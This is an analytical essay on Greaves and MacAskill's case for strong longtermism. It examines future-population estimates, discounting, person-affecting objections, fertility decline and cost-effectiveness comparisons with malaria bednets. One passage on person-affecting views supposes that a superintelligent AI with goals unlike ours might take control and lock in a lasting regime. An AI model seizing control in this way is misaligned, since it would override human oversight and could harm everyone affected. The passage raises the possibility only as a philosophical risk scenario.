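# Future population size in Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

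## The paper's thesis and what it assumes about value

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which starts at some distant date, say a century from now. Its best-known defence is Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a philosophy paper that first circulated in September 2019. The argument starts from how many people have yet to live. If that number is very large, a small change in the odds that those people exist, or that their lives go well, could do more good than anything we could do for people alive now. The case therefore depends heavily on the number of future people and on how the number of lives relates to value.

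Greaves and MacAskill both worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that Greaves directed from 2017 to 2022. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) reworked the thesis, population estimates and calculations from their 2019 draft. In 2025 the paper became chapter 2 of *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access Oxford volume that Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

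The idea is older than the paper. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, implies that we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis, from somewhat broader assumptions, that what matters most is doing what is best for the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years.

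### Expected value and the two clauses

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3, though the ticket pays either £300 or nothing. Likewise, if there is a 1% chance that a trillion people are still to come and a 99% chance that nobody is, the expected number of future lives is ten billion, which matches neither outcome. Raising the chance of the trillion-person future by one in a million would add a million expected lives.

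Greaves and MacAskill state their thesis in terms of ex ante value, the value of an option on the information available when someone has to choose. Axiological strong longtermism is the version about how good our options are. (A separate, deontic version concerns what we ought to do.) In 2021 they gave it two clauses. For the weightiest decisions people now face:

- (i) any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future;
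- (ii) any option close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

If clause (i) is true, we can start looking for the best options by considering only far-future effects, since an option whose far-future effects are bad can't be among the best overall. But clause (i) could be true by coincidence, for example if the same options happened to be best for both the near and the far future, and most of their benefits came early. Clause (ii) excludes that case.

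The thesis covers only three kinds of decision: a society deciding how to spend money on any cause, an individual doing the same, and a young person choosing a career. Greaves and MacAskill consider these the most important decisions there are, so they count the thesis as true even if its claims don't hold for other decisions. The thesis is also purely comparative, so the near-term good available may be large as long as the far-future good is many times larger. The 2019 draft stated the thesis in a single clause and gave it a looser scope, "a wide class of decision situations". It claimed that the best option in those situations is among a fairly small set of options whose long-run effects are best.

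The thesis also doesn't specify how much we should spend on improving the long-term future. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure it would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the most valuable long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney's later chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, describes the standard arguments as establishing only a minimal form of the view, and leaves open whether a more expansive form is right.

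### From one good option to the thesis

The 2021 argument relies on an intermediate claim, the benefit ratio. This is the claim that the largest far-future benefit available from options that do no net harm in the near future is many times the largest near-future benefit available from any option at all.

The two clauses follow from this by a short proof in the appendix. Let N\* be the largest near-future benefit available, F′ the largest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm, and V\* the largest overall benefit. Suppose the ratio is 10, so that F′ is at least 10 × N\*.

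1. The option that yields F′ does no net near-future harm, so its overall benefit is at least F′. The best option overall can't be worse than that, so V\* is at least F′.
2. Take any option with at least 90% of the best overall benefit. Its overall benefit is at least 0.9 × F′.
3. Its near-future part is at most N\*, which is at most a tenth of F′.
4. Subtract. Its far-future part is at least 0.9 × F′ − 0.1 × F′ = 0.8 × F′.

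That gives clause (i): an option with 90% of the best overall benefit has at least 80% of the best far-future benefit. For clause (ii), the option's far-future benefit is at least 9 × N\* − N\* = 8 × N\*, so it does at least eight times as much good in the far future as in the near future.

The proof of clause (i) has to exclude every option that does net harm in the near future. To see why, suppose one option does 100 units of good in the far future but 95 units of net harm in the near future, while another does 10 units of good in the far future and has no net effect in the near future. The second is better overall, by 10 to 5, yet it provides only a tenth of the largest available far-future benefit. Greaves and MacAskill reasonably call the restriction innocuous, since none of their examples relies on a harmful option. Clause (ii) holds without the restriction.

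The strength of the thesis depends on the ratio. For options with 90% of the best overall benefit, a ratio of 2 guarantees only 40% of the best far-future benefit, and a far-future benefit at least 0.8 times the near-future benefit, which is too weak to count as longtermism. A ratio of 100 guarantees 89% of the best far-future benefit, and a far-future benefit at least 89 times the near-future benefit. The 2019 draft had a simpler form of the argument, which showed only that the single best option must have at least nine tenths of the best long-run benefit when the ratio is 10.

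Greaves and MacAskill still have to find one option with a high enough far-future benefit, which is an empirical task. Their near-future benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. On figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. (The 2019 draft used $3,500 per life, or about 0.029 lives per $100.) To reach a ratio of 10, an intervention has to deliver the equivalent of 0.25 lives saved per $100 after the first century.

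Greaves and MacAskill offer the bednet figure as a rough upper bound on near-future benefits. They grant that some more speculative project might do better in the short run, and they set aside work on factory farming, which might also do better, to avoid comparing species. They assume that the benefits of the best near-term programmes would keep pace with spending even at very large sums, which favours bednets, and they leave out any benefits bednets have for the far future. If someone found a near-term project ten times as good, the bar would rise to 2.5 lives per $100. Whether that would matter depends on how far the far-future options exceed the bar, and hence on the number of future lives.

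### When a count of lives measures value

Greaves and MacAskill calculate the far-future benefit of lowering the risk of human extinction by multiplying the reduction in risk by the expected number of future lives. They then compare the result with the number of lives that bednets save. This treats one extra person in the distant future as worth the same as one child who doesn't die of malaria. Total utilitarianism supports this equivalence, at least roughly, because on that view both add a lifetime's welfare to the world.

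The product also depends on an unstated factor, the average welfare of a future life. If future lives contain half as much welfare as ours, the benefit halves, which hardly matters when the other numbers range over many orders of magnitude. Whether average welfare is positive or negative matters much more, because if future lives are on average bad for the people who live them, a larger future population is worse and preventing extinction does harm. Greaves and MacAskill assume that lives on average have significantly positive welfare, and acknowledge that some philosophers doubt it.

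The sum also adds up very small gains across very many people. Some moral theorists refuse to do this when something grave is at stake for someone else. On their view, to use the 2019 draft's example, no number of lollipops would justify letting one person die. Karri Heikkinen argues in a Global Priorities Institute paper that such non-aggregative views pose a challenge to strong longtermism that has had too little attention. Greaves and MacAskill object that these views would also count against acting in other cases where any given stranger gets only a tiny expected benefit, such as when a Briton decides whether to fight in the Second World War or a citizen decides whether to vote. In at least some such cases, they argue, the person plainly ought to act. They acknowledge that their examples leave a gap, because none involves passing up a chance to save many identified people, and choosing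 the far future over the near one may involve doing so.

### Discounting later welfare

The argument also needs the assumption that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. Economists often apply a rate of pure time preference, which reduces the weight of welfare by a fixed percentage for each year of delay simply because it comes later. In the 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill showed the effect of a 1% annual rate. At that rate, welfare t years from now counts 1/1.01^t as much as the same welfare today. If a population of constant size and constant average welfare lasts forever, the share of all discounted welfare that falls after year 100 is 1/1.01^100, or about 37%. The first century holds the other 63%, so all the welfare after it is worth about 59% as much as the welfare within it.

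The draft mistakenly gives this last figure as "about one third". The error may come from using the far future's share of the total instead of its ratio to the first century. Correcting it doesn't affect the argument, because a far future worth 59% of the near future is still nowhere near many times its size.

With this discount and ten billion people per century, everyone who lives after year 100 would together count for about as much as 3.7 billion people today. Larger populations could make up for the discount only for a limited time. A life 10,000 years away would count for less than 10^-43 of a present one, and even the 10^34 lives per century in the 2021 paper's most crowded future would be far too few to compensate.

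Greaves and colleagues support a zero discount rate on welfare by pointing out that the usual reasons for preferring money now don't carry over to welfare. A pound will be worth less to us later because we expect to be richer, but pain will hurt just as much. They ask us to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from it in a hundred years. Saving the two seems clearly right, but someone who discounts at 1% a year would have to save the one, because the two would count for 0.74 and the one for 0.91. Uncertainty about whether later people will exist is not a reason to discount their welfare, since the expected number of lives already allows for it.

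This seems to me a good case among philosophers, where Greaves and MacAskill report a nearly universal consensus for zero.

Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% favoured a rate of zero or very close to it. Among the rest, the median was 1%, and at that rate the argument fails however large the future population is.

### People who never exist

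Another objection, separate from discounting, comes from the person-affecting view that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out early, the people who would have lived later never exist, so their absence is worse for nobody and is therefore at worst neutral. Greaves and colleagues sum up the approach as caring about "making lives good but not about making good lives".

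On such a view, the deaths of those whom the catastrophe kills are still bad. But about eight billion people are alive today, and if the catastrophe comes within the century, most of that harm falls in the near future. The trillions of later lives, which made the product of the multiplication so large, no longer count. Greaves and MacAskill accept that preventing extinction may be better than the best near-term projects only on controversial views about the value of adding people to the world.

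Greaves and MacAskill reply by changing the example. Extinction is one lasting state the world could enter, and they think advanced AI could bring about others. A superintelligent system with goals unlike ours might take control, or an authoritarian ruler might use one to entrench an ideology for as long as civilisation lasts. Either regime might settle space with an enormous workforce. The future population would then be vast whatever we did, but our choices now would affect how well those people lived. The benefit of AI safety work would be the change in the probability of the bad outcome, times the number of lives, times the difference in average welfare between the two futures. Population size still multiplies the result, but the argument doesn't require counting the creation of extra people as a benefit. It also holds if future lives will be bad, as pessimists expect, since making bad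 lives less bad is an improvement.

This depends on who lives in these futures. Greaves and MacAskill allow that the workforce might consist almost entirely of AIs, and argue that such beings could well be conscious and matter morally. If they weren't conscious, a takeover that eliminated humanity would leave a future with no welfare in it, and the original objection would apply just as it does to extinction. The AI risk figure in the 2021 paper covers every catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, without separating those that leave a large population behind, so someone with person-affecting views could use only part of it.

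In *Summary*, a digest of the paper for the institute, Thornley writes that steering AI in this way is important "on all plausible moral views". Whether that is true depends on which views count as plausible. "Wide" person-affecting views support the claim. They match each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare welfare pair by pair, so it doesn't matter that the two futures contain different individuals. "Narrow" views don't support it, because they treat any two outcomes with different people in them as incomparable. Whether an AI regime takes over will surely affect who is born centuries later, so on a narrow view neither future is better than the other. A related theory, on which populations of different sizes are incomparable, doesn't support the claim either unless the two populations happen to be exactly the same size.

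Greaves and MacAskill dismiss both theories as implausible because the theories make so many outcomes incomparable. Climate policy shows the problem with the narrow view. Most of the expected damage from warming will fall on people not yet born, and any serious policy to limit it will change which people are born. On the narrow view, preventing a ruined climate in 2300 therefore wouldn't make the world of 2300 any better.

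## How the paper estimates the number of future lives

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill estimated that the expected number of future people was at least 10^15. In the 2021 revision, they raised this minimum to 10^24, a billion times higher. The higher figure depends on futures in which people or conscious machines live beyond Earth.

### From 10^15 to 10^24

Greaves and MacAskill reached the 2019 figure by assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years (10^7 centuries), that civilisation has at least a 1% chance of lasting until then, and that about 10^10 people live in each century, roughly as now:

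0.01 × 10^7 centuries × 10^10 lives per century = 10^15 lives.

This leaves out everyone who lives in the other 99% of cases, so it is an underestimate if the 1% is right. The grounds for the 1% are thin, though. In the draft, Greaves and MacAskill point out that humans live in far more varied environments than other mammals and can detect and deflect asteroids. They grant that we have also created new dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but say it's hard to be very confident that we will destroy ourselves. They may be right, but that doubt alone doesn't justify giving us a 1% chance of lasting ten million centuries.

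The draft also mentions 10^24 lives, but only as the size of one possible future. In that future, our descendants settle 0.01% of the solar systems around the Milky Way's 100 billion stars, or 10^7 systems. If each has Earth's present population for a billion years (10^7 centuries), the total is 10^7 × 10^10 × 10^7 = 10^24 lives. Greaves and MacAskill used this future to argue that 10^15 was cautious, since a one-in-a-billion credence (degree of belief) in this future would contribute 10^15 expected lives by itself.

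The 2021 revision uses the same number, 10^24, as a lower limit on the expected number of lives. The draft's space scenario alone would give that expected number only if it were certain to happen, so the revision's estimate depends on much larger possible futures.

### Duration and population on Earth

Greaves and MacAskill began their 2021 estimate with evidence about how long species last. Their lowest benchmark is based on the age of Homo sapiens, which has existed for over 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction were a constant 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 per year, it would be about 10%. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 per year, which implies an expected future of at least 87,000 years.

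Greaves and MacAskill take a million years as a second, longer benchmark for how long humanity will survive, because mammal species last between 0.5 and 6 million years on average, and hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) about one million. Technology and geographical spread make us harder to wipe out than other species, so they also consider the interval between mass extinctions, 30 to 100 million years, and the roughly one billion years that Earth will remain habitable.

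None of these benchmarks includes the risks we create ourselves. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, the technical report from which the paper takes its scenarios, Newberry (2021) uses expert surveys and forecasts to put the risk of human extinction in the next century between 1% and 20%. He still uses a lifespan of a million years, because a single century with a 20% risk would reduce the expected lifespan by only a fifth, and if we learned to control such risks we might last hundreds of millions of years. This assumes that the risk later falls. If it stayed at 1% per century, we could expect to last only about 10,000 more years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists neglect of such background risk as one of the three.

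Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2019 UN projection that the world's population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Most estimates of Earth's carrying capacity, the largest population it could sustain, are above 5 billion, and Newberry notes that some reach hundreds or thousands of billions. Greaves and MacAskill think a trillion is at least plausible if technology keeps raising the limit as it has in the past. But for their basic Earth scenario, they use ten billion lives per century for 10^4 centuries, or 10^14 lives in total.

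### Space settlement and digital minds

Space settlement is one of two further possibilities that would remove the limits Earth imposes. The Sun gives off over two billion times the power that reaches Earth and has about five billion years left in its present phase. The Milky Way has well over 250 million rocky planets in habitable zones, and stars will keep forming for roughly ten trillion years.

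The other possibility is digital sentience, or conscious AI. Greaves and MacAskill point out that, on leading philosophical theories, consciousness doesn't have to be biological. Digital beings would survive long space voyages more easily than humans, live in more kinds of places, and need less energy per conscious life.

The paper reproduces six of Newberry's scenarios. The table below lists them and adds a final column, which gives the credence at which each scenario would contribute 10^24 expected lives by itself.

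| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives | Credence that yields 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 | none |
| Earth, digital life | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 | none |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Solar System, digital life | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 | 1 in a million |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 | 1 in a trillion |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 | 1 in 10^21 |

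Newberry bases the populations in space on energy. If Earth's sunlight supports about ten billion people, two billion times as much power could support about 2 × 10^19. "Settling the Solar System" in this sense means building habitats that use the Sun's entire output, which is a far bigger undertaking than a colony on Mars. For the duration, he treats every value between one million and five billion years as equally likely and takes an average of around 2.5 billion. The product is 5 × 10^26 lives, which he rounds to 10^27. (The two Solar System durations in the table differ only through rounding.)

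The estimate for digital minds assumes that each uses roughly 20 watts, as a human brain does. At that rate, 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would power about 10^14 of them, and 1% of the Sun's total output would power about 10^23.

The Milky Way row for biological life contains an apparent error. Newberry says he multiplies the Solar System's capacity by the number of stars in the galaxy, at least 10^11. That gives about 10^30 lives per century, but he prints 10^25, and Greaves and MacAskill repeat it. His stated method would give about 10^41 lives in total for this scenario instead of 10^36. The apparent error makes the future population smaller, so it doesn't help the paper's argument, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact exponents.

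Newberry's list includes larger numbers than the paper's, up to 10^54 lives if digital minds fill every galaxy we could reach. His overall estimate of the expected number is about 10^30.

### Why the large scenarios dominate

It might seem that a serious chance of early extinction would cancel out these enormous futures. Greaves and MacAskill reply that good and bad surprises have very unequal effects on an expected value. Start with the basic Earth future of 10^14 lives. If we decide there is a 50% chance that nobody else will ever live, the expected number falls by half, to 5 × 10^13. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, a future of 10^12 × 10^6 = 10^18 lives. The expected number becomes

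0.99 × 10^14 + 0.01 × 10^18 ≈ 1.01 × 10^16,

about 100 times what it was. If we include both the 50% chance of no future and the 1% chance of the large one, the answer is still about 100 times the starting figure.

The arithmetic is right, and it means that pessimism about the next century isn't enough to make the expected number small. But the result depends almost entirely on the 1% credence in the large future. If that credence were one in a million, the expected number would rise by only 1%. The median wouldn't depend on that credence in this way, because in the example with both changes, a future of more than 10^14 lives has only a 1% chance.

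### Is 10^24 a floor?

Greaves and MacAskill say that "any reasonable estimate" of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24, and that the true figure should be substantially higher. They support this with the general point about large scenarios and with an example, in which a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives. They don't assign a probability to each scenario and add up the results.

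A credence of one in a thousand in the biological Solar System scenario is enough to reach the main estimate of 10^24 future lives, as is a credence of one in a million in the digital version. No scenario confined to Earth is large enough. Even if digital minds were certain to fill the planet for a billion years, at 10^14 lives per century for 10^7 centuries, the total would be 10^21, a thousandth of the main estimate. That estimate therefore requires some credence in a large civilisation in space.

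Greaves and MacAskill defend these credences by arguing that there are no known scientific obstacles to space settlement or digital sentience, so it would be overconfident to rule either out. They also ask whether learning that our civilisation had spread across many solar systems would surprise readers as much as winning the lottery.

Most of us would probably be less surprised by the settlement than by the lottery win, which suggests a credence above one in a hundred million. That isn't enough to reach 10^24 expected lives. The future in the 2019 draft, with ten million settled systems, surely counts as spreading across many solar systems, but at one in a hundred million it contributes only 10^16 expected lives. To expect 10^24 at the same odds, we need a future of 10^32 lives, a hundred million times larger. The lottery comparison helps us judge how likely people are to ever live around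 other stars, but the estimate also depends on how densely they will live there and for how long.

A credence of one in a thousand in a full Solar System is defensible. A credence of one in a hundred thousand also seems defensible, and it would lower the estimate from 10^24 future lives to 10^22. So 10^24 is a fair estimate for someone who takes space settlement seriously, but a reasonable person could arrive at a lower one.

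Greaves and MacAskill also give two lower estimates, because they worry that a case resting on this number alone would be "driven purely by tiny credences in highly speculative scenarios". The low estimate, 10^18, matches a one-in-a-billion credence in the biological Solar System scenario, with no chance of digital minds or of settlement beyond the Solar System. The restricted estimate, 10^14, is the basic Earth scenario, with no chance of a larger population.

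Greaves and colleagues reach 10^14 by a different route, assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion people per century. Thornley repeats this derivation, which is the 2019 calculation with a tenth of the original probability. Greaves and Tarsney later called 10^16 a typical lower-end estimate, which falls between the restricted estimate of 10^14 and the low estimate of 10^18.

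### How conservative the figures are

Newberry and the paper often describe their inputs as conservative. Newberry tests his conclusion on "an extremely conservative reader", who assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to a full settlement of the Solar System and no chance to anything larger. This reader also expects only a trillionth of humanity's resources to support digital minds, each of which needs a billionth of the resources of a biological life. Newberry reports that even on these assumptions, the expected number of future lives is about 10^28.

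His inputs don't seem to produce 10^28. The Solar System scenario contributes 10^-4 × 10^27 = 10^23 expected lives, and Earth adds a negligible 10^14. Using a trillionth of the resources at a billion times the efficiency adds a thousandth to the total, which is therefore still about 10^23. Even a reader who is certain that we will fill the Solar System would expect only 10^27 lives.

Newberry's report links to a simulation whose average could be well above the product of the best guesses if it draws its inputs from wide ranges. But the report doesn't state any ranges that would explain a 100,000-fold gap. The printed figures give the sceptical reader an estimate one tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill treat as the lowest a reasonable person could accept.

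Newberry's most cautious estimate for Earth is lower than the restricted estimate too. It is based only on the age of our species, and gives 10^3 centuries and 10^13 lives. His estimate based on mass extinctions is higher than the restricted one, at 10^16 lives, so the restricted estimate is moderate for an Earthbound future.

Newberry also considers the Doomsday Argument, which would lower the estimate more radically. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If we think of ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, there is a 10% chance that we are among the first tenth, and a one-in-a-trillion chance that we are among the first trillionth. A future of 10^24 people would then be extremely unlikely.

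One of Newberry's replies is that the Doomsday argument, taken literally, gives the total number of people an infinite expected value, but this is true only if the total has no upper limit. If the limit is 10^54, his own largest scenario, the expected total is about 10^11 × (1 + ln 10^43), or 10^13, which is a tenth of the restricted estimate. His other replies are better. On one theory of how to reason from our own existence, we are more likely to find ourselves in a history with more people, and this exactly cancels the Doomsday effect. The argument also gives us only a starting point, which evidence about stars and species can shift. Philosophers haven't settled whether the argument works.

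### What if the population shrinks?

All six scenarios assume that people, or digital minds, will fill the space available to them. But the number of people who will live depends on how many children people have, as well as on carrying capacity. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge a conjecture that the population might decline indefinitely after 2100 because richer societies have fewer children.

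Geruso and Spears (2023) treat this as a serious possibility in *With a Whimper*, a chapter in the same Oxford volume as Greaves and MacAskill's paper. Women need to have about 2.05 children on average to keep the population stable, and two-thirds of people live in countries with lower fertility than that. Annual births worldwide peaked in 2014. Geruso and Spears reported that the UN expected the population to peak in the 2080s, with fertility at 1.86 children per woman in 2100. Two other research groups expected earlier peaks, in the 2070s and 2060s, and fertility of about 1.67 in 2100.

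If world fertility settles at the 2020 US rate of 1.66, each generation will be about 81% as large as the one before (1.66 / 2.05). If that continues, the total across all future generations is finite, roughly five times the size of the first (1 / (1 − 0.81)). A generation now has about four billion births, so the total is around 20 billion. Geruso and Spears use a full demographic model, in which fertility takes some decades to fall, and get fewer than 30 billion.

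About 120 billion people have already been born, so on this projection they make up four-fifths of everyone who will ever live. Any long-run fertility rate between 1.0 and 1.8 children per woman leaves only 20 or 30 billion births to come. Geruso's 2025 summary of the published chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism*, still gives a figure of fewer than 30 billion.

The restricted estimate is over 3,000 times as large. Geruso and Spears don't expect the decline to continue until no one is left. They worry that a later disaster could more easily wipe out a much smaller population.

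In Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), a set of chapter summaries from the same volume, the economist Gustav Alexandrie describes whether the population recovers after a catastrophe in three models of fertility. If a disaster kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only the Malthusian model, in which more resources per person lead to more births, clearly predicts a recovery. If it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the models clearly predicts one. The models cover sudden disasters, and low fertility is a slower process, but they give little support to the idea that populations naturally grow back to whatever size their environment allows.

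The asymmetry argument does offer a reply. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by the demographers Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková, who put the chance that world fertility stays below replacement until 2300 at 90%. Suppose that in all of those cases only 30 billion more people are born, and that the other 10% lead to the full 10^14 lives of the restricted estimate. The expected number is

0.9 × 3 × 10^10 + 0.1 × 10^14 ≈ 10^13.

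So even a 90% chance of permanent decline lowers the estimate only by a factor of ten. To lower it by a factor of almost a thousand, we would have to be 99.9% sure that the decline will never reverse, and a forecast that ends in 2300 can't justify that. There would also be time for a reversal, since the projection with US fertility still has 20 million births a year in 2350, which at current lifespans means well over a billion people alive.

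This reply is sound if the remaining 10% of futures keep their full size. But Geruso and Spears say that no country with low fertility has yet returned to a sustained rate high enough to prevent decline, so a rise before 2300 might not last. They also argue that a shrinking population might not sustain the technical progress of the past century. If so, depopulation would also make space settlement less likely, which would lower the main and low estimates as well as the restricted one.

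Digital minds might avoid this problem, because a civilisation that can copy its members doesn't need a high birth rate. If they arrive before the population has fallen far, human fertility may make little difference to the total. The restricted estimate assigns digital minds zero probability, so it is the most sensitive of the three to a long decline in births.

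## What the estimates imply per $100 spent

To compare work on extinction risk with the bednet benchmark of 0.025 lives per $100, Greaves and MacAskill apply their multiplication to each $100 spent:

lives per $100 = reduction in extinction risk per $100 × expected number of future lives.

If 10^14 people are still to come, lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth 10^-8 × 10^14 = one million lives. With 10^24 people to come, the same reduction is worth 10^16 lives. Under this formula, whoever averts a catastrophe gets credit for the whole expected future, which critics dispute. Each result is also an average (a programme's total effect divided by its total cost), so the next $100 may do less.

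The 2019 draft had no such calculation for asteroids. It relied on Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), which estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level impacts. Greaves and MacAskill report its result as $20 billion to save an expected 8 billion years of life, or $2.50 per year. If a life lasts 50 years, that is $125 per life, or 0.8 lives per $100, about 28 times the draft's figure for bednets.

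The draft applied the formula to AI. Greaves and MacAskill asked readers to suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by 0.001%. With the draft's figure of 10^15 future lives, that works out to 1,000 lives per $100.

Greaves and MacAskill similarly supposed that there is a 1% chance of a world government forming within a century, and that $1 billion of grants would make the average life under it 0.1% better, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts as long as civilisation. This gives one life per $100, or 0.1 on the later restricted estimate of 10^14 lives, which is still four times as good as bednets. In 2021 they dropped this calculation, kept the AI figure, and calculated the figures for asteroids and pandemics from their own inputs.

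### The four calculations

Two of the 2021 cases concern asteroids. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to track objects near Earth that might hit it. By 2012, at a cost of $71 million, the survey had tracked over 90% of the asteroids at least 1 km across, and all those of 10 km or more over 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of these largest asteroids would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth, through deflection or through bunkers and food stocks. They take both assumptions from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, which also puts the chance of such an impact at about 1 in 1.5 million per century. The total reduction in risk is

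1/1,500,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10^-10.

Since $71 million is 710,000 lots of $100, each $100 lowered the risk by about 5 × 10^-16. This figure is ex ante, because the survey's value lay in the chance that it would find a large asteroid on course to hit us. It found none, so in hindsight it saved nobody.

The next case is searching for any large asteroids that the survey missed. Because the survey found no threat, the chance of an impact over the next century is now about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that finding the rest would cost no more than $1.2 billion. Using the same 1% and 5% figures, each $100 lowers the risk by about 2.8 × 10^-19. That is roughly 1/1,700 of the reduction per $100 from the original survey, because the remaining risk is a hundredth as large and the search costs 17 times as much.

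For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill adapt figures from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). They take the risk of extinction from a pandemic in the next 100 years as 1 in 22,000, and assume that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce it by 1%. That sum is 2.5 billion lots of $100, so each $100 would on average reduce the probability of extinction by (1/22,000 × 0.01) / 2.5 billion, or about 1.8 × 10^-16.

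Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within the century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5, or 10^-12 per $100.

The table gives the resulting lives per $100, rounded as in the paper. It also gives the break-even population, the expected number of future lives at which each kind of spending would only match bednets in lives per $100. This is 0.025, the figure for bednets, divided by the risk reduction per $100.

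| Spending | Risk reduction per $100 | Main estimate (10^24) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) | Break-even population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey to 2012 | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Remaining large asteroids | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1.8 × 10^-16 | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
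| AI safety | 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Bednets | n/a | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | n/a |

On the main estimate, even the least effective option is over ten million times as good as bednets, so moderate errors in the inputs hardly matter. On the low estimate, the search for remaining asteroids is only about 11 times as good as bednets, barely above a benefit ratio of ten. The other three options are still thousands of times as good or more.

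The restricted estimate is a much harder test. The Spaceguard Survey is only twice as good as bednets, and nobody can fund it again because astronomers have already found those asteroids. Pandemic preparedness does about 70% as much good as bednets, and finding the remaining asteroids does about a 900th as much. AI safety does 4,000 times as much. Greaves and MacAskill say that their thesis holds even on the restricted estimate, but of these four calculations, only the one for AI safety supports them.

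Spending $100 on AI safety does as much good as spending it on bednets if the expected future population is 25 billion, which is two and a half centuries of people at ten billion per century. Geruso and Spears project a similar total, fewer than 30 billion future births, if low fertility persists. A 10% chance of a reversal in fertility raises the expected number to about 10^13. With that many people, AI safety is 400 times as good as bednets, but the Spaceguard Survey would have been only a fifth as good as bednets.

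Strong longtermism requires more than breaking even. A benefit ratio of ten requires a future population ten times the break-even figure for each intervention. At that ratio, the 2019 estimate of 10^15 lives would be enough for AI safety and the original asteroid survey, but not quite enough for pandemic preparedness, which needs 1.4 × 10^15.

### What the asteroid searches cost

On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, even the Spaceguard Survey's narrow advantage over bednets depends on which cost figure we use. Newberry makes the same assumptions about risk as Greaves and MacAskill but puts the cost at $600 million. The survey saves about 33,000 lives in expectation, so at that cost each life costs $18,000. That is about 0.006 lives per $100, less than a quarter of what bednets achieve. At $71 million, each life would cost about $2,100.

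The two costs cover different periods. Newberry reports a 2013 estimate that the programme had cost around $70 million by then. He also gives $600 million as a reasonable total "to date", which includes several more years of spending. His source for the $600 million is a 2019 article about the rapid growth of NASA's planetary defence budget.

The lower cost seems to match this benefit better. Open Philanthropy's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013), a brief review by a grant-making organisation, cites NASA's statement that astronomers had found all the near-Earth asteroids over 10 km across. By September 2011 they had also found 911 of an estimated 981 over 1 km. Congress had by then set a new target of finding 90% of those over 140 metres, and later spending on smaller asteroids did little to reduce extinction risk. But Newberry warns that the $70 million may leave out some costs.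 If the true figure was above about $133 million, the survey did worse than bednets on the restricted estimate.

Newberry's report also allows a comparison that ignores future generations. An asteroid between 1 and 10 km across hits Earth about once every 5,000 centuries and, according to a 1992 NASA estimate, could kill a quarter of the world's population. Newberry takes this to be 1.9 billion people and again assumes that advance warning prevents a twentieth of the harm. The survey would then save an expected 19,000 lives, or one for about every $31,600 spent if it cost $600 million.

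If we use the paper's own cost figure of $71 million instead, each of those lives costs about $3,700, slightly less than a life saved by bednets. The survey was therefore about as good as bednets for people alive this century. Its far-future benefit on the restricted estimate was less than twice as large, which is far too small a difference to support strong longtermism.

For the remaining asteroids, Newberry is far more optimistic than Greaves and MacAskill. He multiplies the 1 in 150 million risk by 10^14 lives, which gives an expected loss of about 670,000, and divides the $1.2 billion cost by that to get just under $1,800 per life. This would be less than bednets cost per life saved. But he assumes that every impact would end humanity and that every detected asteroid is harmless, so he leaves out the 1% and the 5% he applied to the original survey. Including them raises the cost 2,000-fold,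 to about $3.6 million per life.

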